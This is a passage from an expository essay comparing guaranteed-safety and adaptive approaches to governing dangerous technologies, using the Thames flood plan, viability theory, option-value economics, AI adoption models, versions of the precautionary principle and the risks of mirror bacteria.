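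The plan allows for a change of course before a flood happens. The fact sheet *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the threshold for raising the defences downstream of the barrier. Engineers estimate the water level at Southend that has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded in any year, and the defences need raising when this estimate passes 5.24 metres. Even this trigger depends on a model, because engineers cannot read such a level off a gauge.

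The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the first full update, in 2023, brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. Changing the deadlines does not change the required heights. The plan resembles the guaranteed-solution approach in that it starts from a fixed standard of protection and leaves only the means and the timing open.

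The update shows that the agency will revise its plan when the evidence changes, but it cannot show that London will stay dry. Haasnoot and colleagues tried their method on a simplified version of the Rhine delta, and they cite an earlier warning that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Flooding is also a favourable case for adaptive planning, because the sea rises slowly, people can measure it, and a public agency is in charge.

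*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a similar mechanism for AI. Stricter access controls, independent reviews or suspensions would take effect automatically if systems reached certain capabilities or certain kinds of incident occurred. Institutions would review their arrangements every three or six months, much more often than on the Thames. Xavier has not tested the proposal. Its success would depend on finding a measurement that rises well before the harm occurs, as the estimated water level does at Southend.

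### Which states still have a future

"Keep your options open" is vague advice, as Croy's objection brought out. Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and others developed, gives it an exact meaning. One needs a description of how the system changes, a list of permitted controls and a set of acceptable states, K. A state is viable if some course of action, starting from there, keeps the system in K for ever. The set of all viable states, the "viability kernel", is

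V = {x₀ in K : some sequence of permitted controls keeps xₜ in K at every step t}.

Suppose that a single number x measures the danger from a technology. Left alone, it grows by half at each step. Regulators can reduce it by an amount u, which cannot exceed 2, so that

xₜ₊₁ = 1.5xₜ − uₜ, with 0 ≤ uₜ ≤ 2.

Any danger up to 10 is acceptable. At full effort, x changes by 0.5x − 2 in one step, so it decreases if it starts below 4, stays the same at 4, and increases if it starts above 4. The table shows what the regulators can achieve from three starting points by using as much effort as they can.

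| Step | Starting at 3 | Starting at 4 | Starting at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 4 | 7.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 9.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 11.59 |

Only states up to 4 are viable. If the danger starts at 5, half the acceptable limit of 10, it passes the limit at the fifth step even with full effort throughout. The danger may therefore be within the limit now when it is already too late to keep it there. A regulator who compared only the current danger with the limit would see no cause for alarm.

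A trigger must therefore be set at 4 or lower, and lower still if the regulators are slow. If they need three steps to pass a law, and the danger grows unchecked in the meantime, they must start when x is no more than 4/1.5³, or about 1.2, which is less than an eighth of the acceptable limit. They also need a margin for measurement error, because a danger that starts at 4.01 under full effort is still only 4.08 after five steps and looks stable, but passes the limit of 10 at the sixteenth.

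Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021) describe the same trap in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, which models a lake polluted by phosphorus from farms. The lake must stay clear, and the farms must be able to release enough phosphorus to stay in business. The farmers can reduce their releases only at a limited rate, and the lake recycles the phosphorus it already contains faster as the concentration rises. In some states the lake is still clear but will not stay clear, even if the farmers reduce their releases as fast as they can.

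People outside the kernel can relax the limits, strengthen the controls or change how the system behaves. In the numerical example, raising the acceptable limit from 10 to 20 only postpones failure from the fifth step to the seventh. Stronger controls help if they come early. Regulators need a maximum control of 2.5 to hold the danger at 5, but if they first spend four steps at the old maximum, they need more than 4.5. Slowing growth from 50% to 40% per step would also make 5 just viable. Alvarez and colleagues note that changing the system is generally harder, since in their case it means altering the lake.

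Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management*, distinguish between viable states that stay acceptable without any intervention, called "shelters", and those that stay acceptable only with continued management. In the example, the only shelter is zero. Regulators who start at 3 can reach it in four steps and then stop intervening, but those who start at 4 must make the maximum effort forever, and a single lapse puts them outside the kernel.

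Kittel and colleagues also describe a "lake dilemma" that arises in some systems. People can either keep conditions acceptable by managing the system forever, or pass through an unacceptable period to reach a shelter, where conditions stay acceptable without management. If the unacceptable period would kill everybody, they have to go on managing. Advocates of guaranteed solutions can fairly ask how long any institution could do that without a lapse.

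Under the theory, the two approaches are also closer than their advocates usually suggest, because calling a state viable is a guarantee that depends on a world model. Researchers can calculate viable states when the model is small. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2009) does so for hake and anchovy off Peru, and Kittel and colleagues used three variables to represent the climate, the world economy and knowledge of renewable energy. Nobody has a comparable model of a technology that is still being invented.

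If people disagree about the model, they can count as safe only the states from which one strategy works under every competing model, which Alvarez and colleagues call guaranteed viability. In the example, if the danger might grow by anywhere from 50% to 60% per step, the highest safe state falls from 4 to about 3.3, so uncertainty is a reason to intervene earlier. Adaptive governance still depends less on its model than a full guarantee does, because regulators can measure the danger again at every step and correct the model while they remain inside the kernel.

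### What the case needs

Adaptive governance needs warnings that arrive while the system is still viable, and early enough for people to interpret them, agree on a response and carry it out. Only evidence can show whether real warnings come that early. The Thames plan allows thirty years between choosing an option and needing it. When a technology can change a great deal within a year, the response has to be ready before the warning comes, which is why triggers are fixed in advance.

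Someone must have the authority and the means to act. In the example, everything depends on the maximum value of u, which is close to zero for a regulator who is legally entitled to intervene but cannot enforce the decision. The authority must reach everyone who could cause the harm, just as a guarantee must, and it must last and survive disagreement among the parties about which outcomes are acceptable.

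Finally, the errors must be survivable. The danger in the example grows gradually, so regulators can see it coming. If one trial could raise it from 1 to 20, no trigger would help, however low. Advocates of adaptive governance answer that people should make trials smaller, and often they can. Engineers can run a new reactor at low power before full power. But a laboratory cannot keep a release small if the organism can spread by itself, so adaptive governance can help only before the release.

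## What option value recommends

An irreversible step takes away people's chance to use what they learn afterwards. Economists have put a value on this loss since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves it out. Waiting avoids the loss, but this makes waiting more valuable only if it brings information that people can use. In some cases, a small trial or a safer design is worth more than waiting until somebody can guarantee the outcome.

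### The value of waiting to learn

The original problem concerned wild land. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) restate it for a planner who decides how much of a tract to develop now and how much later. Development is irreversible. The planner knows what development would yield now, but not what the land will be worth later. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is to develop either all of the available land or none of it. Whatever the planner chooses first, they will learn the land's later value before the second decision, perhaps because researchers are studying the plants there.

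A planner who expects to learn nothing picks the use with the higher average value. A planner who expects to learn can pick the better use in each case, and the average of the best outcomes is never lower than the best of the averages. If D and P are the later values of the land when developed and when preserved, and E is an average weighted by probability, the gain from learning is

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

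This gain is the quasi-option value. It is never negative, and it exists even for people who do not mind risk. A planner who develops everything at once gets none of it, because there is no decision left that the information could improve.

The same reasoning applies to a technology. Suppose a government can adopt one now, later or never, and cannot withdraw it after adoption. Adopting now yields a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period it yields a benefit of 50 if the technology is safe, which has a probability of 0.9, and a loss of 400 if it is not. The expected value is 10 + 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 400 = 15, so adoption passes a simple cost-benefit test.

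A government that waits gives up the first 10. If it learns nothing, it will still adopt in the second period, for an expected value of 45 − 40 = 5. If it learns for certain whether the technology is safe, it will adopt only a safe one, and the expected value is 0.9 × 50 = 45. The difference, 40, is the quasi-option value. It exceeds the 10 lost by waiting, so the government should wait.

Fisher and Hanemann analyze a partly hypothetical case involving a wild relative of maize that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and might help breeders create a perennial crop. Under their assumptions, the expected future benefits were about $3.1 billion from developing the land and less than $0.8 billion from preserving it. The option value was $328 million, so development was worthwhile only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. An option value makes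 an irreversible step harder to justify, but a large enough benefit can still justify it.

### Two option values

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised a different measure from the study of financial options. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes it from quasi-option value, which measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. The Dixit-Pindyck option value measures how much someone gains from being able to wait, rather than having to choose between now and never. In the example, the best choice between now and never is worth 15, and waiting with full learning is worth 45, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 30.

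Traeger connects them through two other quantities. The net present value, 15 here, compares adopting now with never adopting. The "simple option value", 5 here, is what a later chance to adopt would be worth without any learning. The government should wait if the quasi-option value and the simple option value together exceed the net present value. Here they total 40 + 5 = 45, which exceeds 15 by 30, so the government should wait, and the Dixit-Pindyck value is 30. If the total were less than the net present value, the Dixit-Pindyck value would be zero, because nobody has to use an option to wait.

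Comparing the quasi-option value alone with the net present value can easily lead to the wrong decision, because it leaves out the simple option value. In one of Traeger's examples, acting now has a net present value of 1. If a payoff one period later is worth 90% of the same payoff now, the quasi-option value is 0.45 and the simple option value is 0.9. Waiting is better because the two add up to 1.35, even though the quasi-option value alone is less than 1.

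Usage is also inconsistent. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses that name for the quantity that equals 30 in the example. It also reports that estimates from real decisions are scarce. A study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

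### A warning test or a safe design

Certainty is a generous assumption. Suppose that waiting instead gives the government time for a test that detects a dangerous technology with probability s and never raises a false alarm. The government adopts unless the alarm sounds. A dangerous technology then gets through with probability 0.1 × (1 − s), and waiting is worth

45 − 40(1 − s) = 5 + 40s.

This exceeds 15 once s is above 0.25, so even a test that misses almost three-quarters of dangers is worth waiting for, because the wait costs only 10 and a missed danger costs 400. False alarms reduce the value of waiting because they lead the government to reject safe technologies. A test that catches half of the dangers is still worth waiting for if it wrongly flags fewer than about 22% of safe technologies as dangerous.

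Waiting for a test is a simple form of adaptive governance. To represent the guaranteed-solution approach, suppose that engineers can already build a protected version of the technology for an extra 20. It pays 10 now and 50 later whether or not the underlying technology is dangerous. But if the technology is dangerous, the protection fails with probability q, and the government loses 400 instead of gaining 50. The protected version is worth

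10 + 50 − 20 − 0.1 × 450q = 40 − 45q.

| Chance that the protection fails (q) | Value of the protected version | Waiting is better if s exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.875 |
| 0.25 | 28.75 | 0.594 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 0.3125 |

If the protection always works, the government should use it at once unless the test catches more than 87.5% of dangers. If the protection fails half the time, a test that catches a third of dangers is better. Above a failure rate of about 0.56, even adopting the technology unprotected is better than using the protection. The harm is equally irreversible in every row, so irreversibility alone cannot settle the choice between the two approaches. The choice depends on q, which reflects how much a guarantee can be trusted, and on s, which reflects whether institutions can notice a danger and act on it.

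The government could also wait for the test and build the protected version only if the alarm sounds. With perfect protection, waiting would then be worth 5 + 43s, and the test would need to catch about 81% of dangers instead of 87.5%.

These figures change greatly if the possible harm is more severe. With a loss of 4,000 instead of 400, adopting the unprotected technology now would lose 345 on average, so the other choices have to beat refusing it, which is worth zero. Waiting for the test is better than refusing only if s exceeds about 0.89, and the protected version is better only if q is below about 0.1. With a loss of 40,000, the thresholds are about 0.99 and 0.01. Both approaches have to be far more reliable when the harm is extreme, and a society that cannot make either reliable enough should do without the technology. If the possible loss has no upper limit, expected values no longer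 give an answer, and people need another rule, such as maximin.

### Learning that requires use

The 1974 model assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. This is often false. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) gives the example of drilling for oil, where a deeper hole is more likely to show whether there is any. When people can learn only by acting, they gain no information by waiting. The paper describes a 1984 model by the economist A. Myrick Freeman in which any development, however small, reveals everything. In that model, the planner should never leave the whole area untouched, and may do best to develop only the smallest possible amount.

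In the worked example, suppose the government adopts the technology in a fraction x of the country. The trial yields a benefit of 10x. If it reveals a danger, the government cannot withdraw the technology from the trial area and loses 400x, but can still keep it out of the rest of the country. If a trial of any size reveals whether the technology is dangerous, a trial is worth 45 − 30x. A trial covering 1% of the country is worth 44.7, almost as much as learning this without using the technology.

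Small trials are less attractive if they seldom reveal anything. If a trial covering a fraction x reveals a danger with probability x, its value is

10x + 45 − 40[x² + (1 − x)] = 5 + 50x − 40x².

The x² term accounts for dangers that the trial reveals, and the (1 − x) term accounts for those it misses. The best trial covers 62.5% of the country and is worth about 20.6, compared with 15 for full adoption and 5 for waiting. It also carries a risk of permanently losing 250.

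This link between use and learning comes from Gans (2025), *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. Gans finds that the prospect of learning is a reason to adopt faster if adoption is reversible. In the worked example, a government that could withdraw the technology before the loss occurred should adopt it everywhere, for an expected value of 55. If adoption is irreversible, the effect of learning depends on what the government would have done without it. An optimistic government that would have adopted fully should hold back, in this case to 62.5%. But a pessimistic one may have a reason to go ahead. If the probability of danger is 15% instead of 10%, full adoption loses 7.5 on average, but a trial covering 58% of the country, followed by full adoption if nothing goes wrong, gains about 2.9.

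For reversible adoption, Gans derives the maximum probability of harm at which a planner should still adopt the technology. If adoption brings a benefit b in each period and harmful AI causes damage d, the limit is b/d for a planner who cannot learn from use and (1 + δ)b/(d + δb) for one who can, where δ is the weight given to the second period. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, learning raises the limit from 25% to about 39%. Gans's 2024 manuscript prints the denominator with a minus sign, but the payoffs in its proof give a plus.

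Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and describes them as having precedents. The argument for trials is much weaker for the worst harms, because it assumes that a trial risks only its own share of the total loss. If a trial in one town could release an organism that spreads everywhere, the loss would be 400 whatever the size of the trial. The trial would then be worth 5 + 10x, which is only its small earnings plus the value of waiting without learning.

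In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a procedure for learning from use. A regulator first decides whether to allow general release or require a test on a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. In their model, taxing developers for expected harm works less well because developers may be too optimistic and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. As a real example of limited release, they cite the AI company Anthropic, which restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about its risks. They find testing valuable when uncertainty is high and deployment is reversible. Even then, a test leaves some doubt, because a system's full consequences may appear only in the long run.

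### How fast to adopt

A two-period model cannot show how quickly adoption should proceed. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that spreads through many sectors of an economy over time. It raises growth but may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. They find that adoption should be gradual and typically convex, starting slowly and accelerating as confidence grows. The sectors where the technology could do the least damage should adopt it first.

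A sector should adopt when its extra output in a year exceeds

µ × λ × η × L.

Here µ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the total future loss from being stuck. In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper, µ starts at 0.2, λ is 0.05 (an average of 20 years until a disaster, if one is coming), and η is 0.5 (half of the sectors that use the technology would be stuck). The extra output therefore initially has to exceed 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%, of L.

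The old technology in the example improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it improves by 3.8%, almost 60. The formula implies that the first sectors should adopt after about 18 years at the 2.6% rate and about 9 years at the 3.8% rate. By the time the last sectors adopt, the probability of disaster has fallen to about 3% at the lower rate and 1% at the higher one.

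Perhaps surprisingly, the better technology should take longer to spread fully. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison.

The result also depends on the assumption that society learns about the technology at the same rate whether every sector uses it or none does, which Gans calls "lab learning". This assumption is plausible for misuses that experts can recognise in advance, but less so for effects that appear only when millions of people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say that early use could increase the risks or help people learn about them, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. The figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate how the model works and should not be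 used as a timetable.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning from both the passage of time and use of the technology. Their regulator does not know what a firm has learned privately or how much risk it will accept. They prove that an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology by each date, gives the best result in the worst case. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would proceed if it controlled the technology itself, and revises it as evidence arrives. The firm may go more slowly than the cap allows. If it does, it is keeping open the option of stopping, which also benefits society.

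The speed limit draws on both approaches because it is a provisional rule with a mathematical guarantee. But the worst case in the proof covers only what firms might know and want. The regulator still needs a sound estimate of how likely the technology is to be dangerous and how much harm it could do, and the limit gives no protection if that estimate is badly wrong.

### When protection is irreversible too

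Protection can itself involve irreversible spending, as with the switch away from fossil fuels. The prospect of learning more is a reason to emit less now, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time. But it is also a reason to delay replacing coal plants, because nobody can recover the money if warming turns out to be mild.

In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr review earlier work on how uncertainty affects when to reduce pollution. Pindyck found that greater uncertainty about the future cost of pollution was a reason to delay investment in reducing it. Charles Kolstad, and separately Alistair and David Ulph, found that the answer depended on technical assumptions about people's preferences and how they learn, though the Ulphs left sunk investment out of their model. Saphores and Carr studied a pollutant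 whose quantity in the environment varies at random. They found that society should cut emissions immediately when this uncertainty is large enough, but they found no simple rule for when it is small.

In the worked example, whether to wait depends on the size of the possible loss and on h, the chance that a danger, if there is one, does its harm before the government learns of it. Suppose that people already use the technology and that the government can add perfect protection for 20. If it adds the protection now, there is a 0.9 probability that the technology is safe and the money is wasted. If it waits, it pays for protection only if it discovers a danger, but the harm may come first. Waiting therefore costs 45h + 2(1 − h) on average, and the government should add the protection now if h exceeds about 0.42. If the possible loss is 4,000 instead of 400, it should do so if h exceeds about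 0.045.

A climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) shows the same pattern. Waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of rapid tipping favour early action. The case for paying early for protection against severe harms is therefore strong, even when the money will probably turn out to be wasted.

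Even without sunk costs, the prospect of learning does not always justify more caution. Larry Epstein showed this in 1980 and, as Attanasi and Montesano report, gave sufficient conditions under which it does. They concern how the benefit of doing a little more now varies with what people might believe later. Better information spreads those possible beliefs further apart. If the benefit is a concave function of beliefs, this spread lowers its average and people should do less now, whereas if it is convex, they should do more.

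Learning can justify more pollution, as a simple example shows. Suppose a factory gains e − e²/2 from emitting an amount e in each of two periods. Total emissions T cause damage of θT²/2, where θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and nobody can remove past emissions. The owner counts the damage in full. If the owner will not learn θ before the second period, the best plan is to emit 0.5 in each period. If the owner will learn θ by then, the best plan is to emit 0.6 in the first period, then 1 if the pollution is harmless and 0.2 if it is not. Emitting more at first makes sense because the owner can still cut back if the pollution turns out to be harmful. This argument for higher initial emissions fails for harms that later restraint cannot limit.

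### Waiting until the danger is smaller

Delay may also give people time to make the technology safer. In the worked example, suppose waiting brings no test, but one period of research makes a dangerous technology harmless with probability m. Waiting is then worth 5 + 45m, which is more than immediate adoption is worth if m exceeds about 0.22.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI far more capable than people. If such AI could cure disease and ageing, a delay would mean many deaths it could have prevented, since about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom first compares launching it now with never launching it. If people have 40 years left on average without it and would have 1,400 if it succeeds, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as its chance of killing everyone is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years,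 that limit falls to about 33%.

When Bostrom allows for safety progress, the best delay is longest if progress is fairly slow. Rapid progress soon makes a launch safe enough. Negligible progress gives little reason to wait, though a very high initial risk may then justify never launching. These results count only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom leaves future generations to later work, but cites an earlier paper showing that counting them can, in theory, make even very long delays worthwhile.

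In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can limit both the monthly risk of losing control of AI and the delay to development, which could let a rival overtake. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the risk limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a laboratory's computing power, the research would take about 17 months. Development can take at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus a permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both limits.

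One plan that can work is to spend the first months entirely on safety and then repeat the original course of development. Because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to keep to the original pace, leaving more for safety research. At the lowest productivity at which a version of this plan keeps both promises, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. An 8% chance of irreversibly losing control is still very high, so a regulator could keep both promises without making the technology safe by the standards of aviation or nuclear power. Gan's figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces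 the risk.

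## What the precautionary principle requires

Calculating option value requires estimates of a harm's likelihood and severity. The precautionary principle is meant for decisions in which nobody has good estimates. It is a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. Supporters of guaranteed solutions and of adaptive governance both appeal to it, and each can cite a version that favors their approach.

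### Three versions

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at the United Nations' Earth Summit in 1992, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out one reason for inaction but leaves governments wide discretion over how to respond. A government could comply by banning an activity or by monitoring it, and could reject an expensive measure as not cost-effective.

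In 1998, scientists, lawyers and environmental activists agreed on a much stronger version of the principle at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. It covers any activity that threatens human health or the environment, however slightly, and places the burden of proof on the activity's proponents. This is close to the guaranteed-solution approach, expressed as a rule of evidence. But the participants did not specify how much proof would be enough. If the standard were one failure in a billion hours, as for aircraft, the rule would ban most new technologies.

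The European Commission's *Communication on the precautionary principle* (2000) is closer to adaptive governance. The Commission held that protective measures should be proportionate to the level of protection a society has chosen, and that regulators should examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. The measures are provisional, staying in force while the science is incomplete and the risk is too high to impose on people, and regulators review them as evidence arrives. The Commission warned against aiming for zero risk, though it accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. European law already required producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives to show that their products were safe before selling them. The Commission was willing to extend this duty case by case but refused to make it a general principle.

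These versions differ most when no one ever produces the missing evidence. Under the Wingspread rule, the activity stays forbidden, and only its proponents have a reason to do the research. The Commission would also keep a restriction in place, but wanted regulators to be able to make someone responsible for producing the evidence.

### A rule that forbids every course

Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution, set out in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that it gives no guidance. Withholding a vaccine harms people too, and a country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal. Regulation can also cause harm, so its proponents would have to prove it harmless, and they can't. The principle therefore forbids acting, refraining and taking precautions. Sunstein thinks people find it helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. They notice new and vivid dangers,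 for instance, but few count the benefits they never received.

This is a good objection to the Wingspread statement as worded, but a weak one to the Rio version, which Sunstein considers sensible if rather obvious.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel proposes a way to make the principle usable. It has to state how serious the harm must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what precaution should follow. Steel also requires consistency, which means that a standard cannot justify a precaution it would also rule out. Suppose the standard is to restrict any activity with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe. Greenhouse gas emissions meet that standard. It permits a gradually rising carbon tax as a precaution, because some people would lose their jobs but there is no plausible route to catastrophe. It rules out shutting down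 every fossil fuel plant next week, because hospitals would lose power and food deliveries would stop. If several precautions pass, Steel prefers the one with the fewest harmful side effects.

Consistency answers the objection that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis, as long as at least one course of action meets the standard. In an arms race, building a weapon and letting a rival build it first may both plausibly lead to catastrophe. The standard then rules out both, and decision-makers have to adopt a less demanding standard or compare the two dangers directly.

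Sunstein supports precaution in some cases. The 2006 principle of special precautions against catastrophe rests on three claims: people underrate very large but improbable losses, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits decades later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities. Calculating costs and benefits more accurately, and spending somewhat more as insurance, would address the first two problems. Only the third is a reason to consider maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and even then Sunstein would ask what it costs.

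### When to assume the worst

Maximin is absurd when applied to every decision. The economist John Harsanyi showed this in 1975 with the example of a New Yorker who has a tedious, badly paid job and is offered a much better one in Chicago. Taking the new job means flying there, and the plane might crash, so under maximin the New Yorker should keep the old one.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is a bad general rule and asks when it is a reasonable one. Gardiner takes three conditions from John Rawls and adds a requirement of realism. Maximin is reasonable when:

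- decision makers have no reliable information about probabilities;
- they care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept;
- the outcomes they fear are realistic.

Harsanyi's traveller knows that flying is very safe and badly wants the job, so the conditions fail and the traveller should go.

Nuclear power as a replacement for coal also fails, though less obviously. Serious reactor accidents are realistic, but operators have decades of accident records, even if these are little help in judging the very worst cases, and people care a good deal about having electricity. The cautious option also guarantees very little. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity generation and health*, estimated that air pollution from coal killed roughly 25 people in Europe for every terawatt-hour of electricity,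 compared with well under one death for nuclear power. A government that burns coal to avoid an unlikely reactor accident accepts nearly certain harm from air pollution. It would do better to compare expected harms.

Gardiner's conditions can be hard to apply because people who agree about the danger may disagree about the gains. Bostrom's 2026 calculation about superintelligence gives great weight to the deaths that the technology might prevent. Anyone who accepts this weighting cares very much about gains above the minimum, and so cannot use maximin to justify refusing the technology. The realism requirement is also hard to apply, because calling one outcome realistic and another fanciful already requires a rough judgement of probability, which decision makers supposedly cannot make. Gardiner can fairly reply that people often know a mechanism is plausible without being able to estimate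 its probability, but the line between realistic and fanciful outcomes will still be disputed in hard cases.

### Losses without a limit

Most economists would rather multiply each loss by its probability than assume the worst. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman proved a "dismal theorem" that gives conditions under which this method fails.

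Suppose, for example, that a technology could cause a loss of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. If each loss is one-twentieth as likely as the one before, with probabilities of 1/20, 1/400 and so on, the losses add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on to the expected loss, and the total never exceeds 1. If each is one-fifth as likely as the one before, with probabilities of 1/5, 1/25 and so on, they add 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians say that a distribution has a "fat tail" when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly, as it does in the second case.

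Weitzman argued that climate change is this kind of risk. Nobody has observed the effects of very large, rapid warming, so scientists must estimate the spread of possible temperatures from limited data, and uncertainty about that spread makes the tail fatter. The tail stays fat after any finite number of observations. Weitzman also assumed that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions imply that society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for one extra guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

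Critics attacked the assumption about people who have almost nothing. William Nordhaus pointed out in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that it implies paying almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of extinction, which no society does. Robert Pindyck showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that once the value of an extra unit of consumption has a ceiling, a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange noted that even if one small extra unit is infinitely valuable, the total that society should pay is finite, because it cannot spend more than it has.

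These replies remove the infinity, and Weitzman agreed that losses must have some ceiling. But the result may then depend heavily on where analysts set that ceiling. In the fat-tailed example, the expected loss is 1,022 if losses cannot exceed a billion and 8,190 if they cannot exceed a trillion, and nobody has data on losses that large. The theorem is also not an argument for any particular precaution. If using a technology and refusing it both have unlimited expected losses, the calculation cannot rank them, which is a mathematical version of the paralysis Sunstein described.

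### Bostrom's rule

Maximin has a further problem with existential risks, because no available choice reduces them to zero and every option therefore has the same worst outcome. Bostrom observed in 2002 that maximin would then require people to choose whatever is best on the assumption that everyone is doomed, and so to party as if there were no tomorrow.

Bostrom proposed instead to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Suppose a society that refuses a technology faces a 2% chance of such a catastrophe from other causes. Adopting the technology would reduce that chance to 0.5% but add a 1% chance that the technology itself causes one. The total risk would then be about 1.5%, so under Bostrom's rule the society should adopt it. If the technology's own risk were 3%, the society should refuse it.

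The rule therefore does not inherently favor waiting. A guarantee that takes ten years is worth waiting for only if it removes more risk than the world faces during those ten years. Bostrom offered the rule as a rule of thumb, and it should remain one, because following it literally would mean sacrificing any amount of ordinary welfare for a tiny reduction in existential risk. Applying it also requires at least rough probabilities, which people facing Gardiner's kind of decision do not have.

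### Precaution as a wider choice

In *Risk, precaution and science* (2007), Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, treats the precautionary principle as a way of conducting the inquiry and thinks it is a mistake to look for a decision rule in it. Ordinary risk assessment works when people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Often they know the outcomes but not the probabilities, disagree about which outcomes matter, or do not know what could happen. In those situations, precaution means also examining the claimed benefits, other ways of meeting the same need, and evidence from people whom the experts would not normally consult. The public can then choose among several directions for a technology instead of accepting or refusing the one on offer.

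The Wingspread statement similarly calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people affected and considers every alternative, though critics usually discuss only the burden of proof. Considering alternatives can settle a case that arguments about probability cannot, because a small risk is hard to justify when a safer method does the same job. But Stirling's advice does not specify when to stop consulting and decide.

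### The case of mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. None exists, and evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse every such molecule at once. Some researchers had begun early work towards making one when Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science* in December 2024. They estimated that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and argued that nobody should do so.

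Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium that entered the body through a small wound might therefore multiply unchecked. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might leave it alone. It might also find enough food, because common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness. According to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, this changed the minds of many of the scientists who issued the warning, who had first thought that a mirror bacterium would starve because its food would have the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections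 in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

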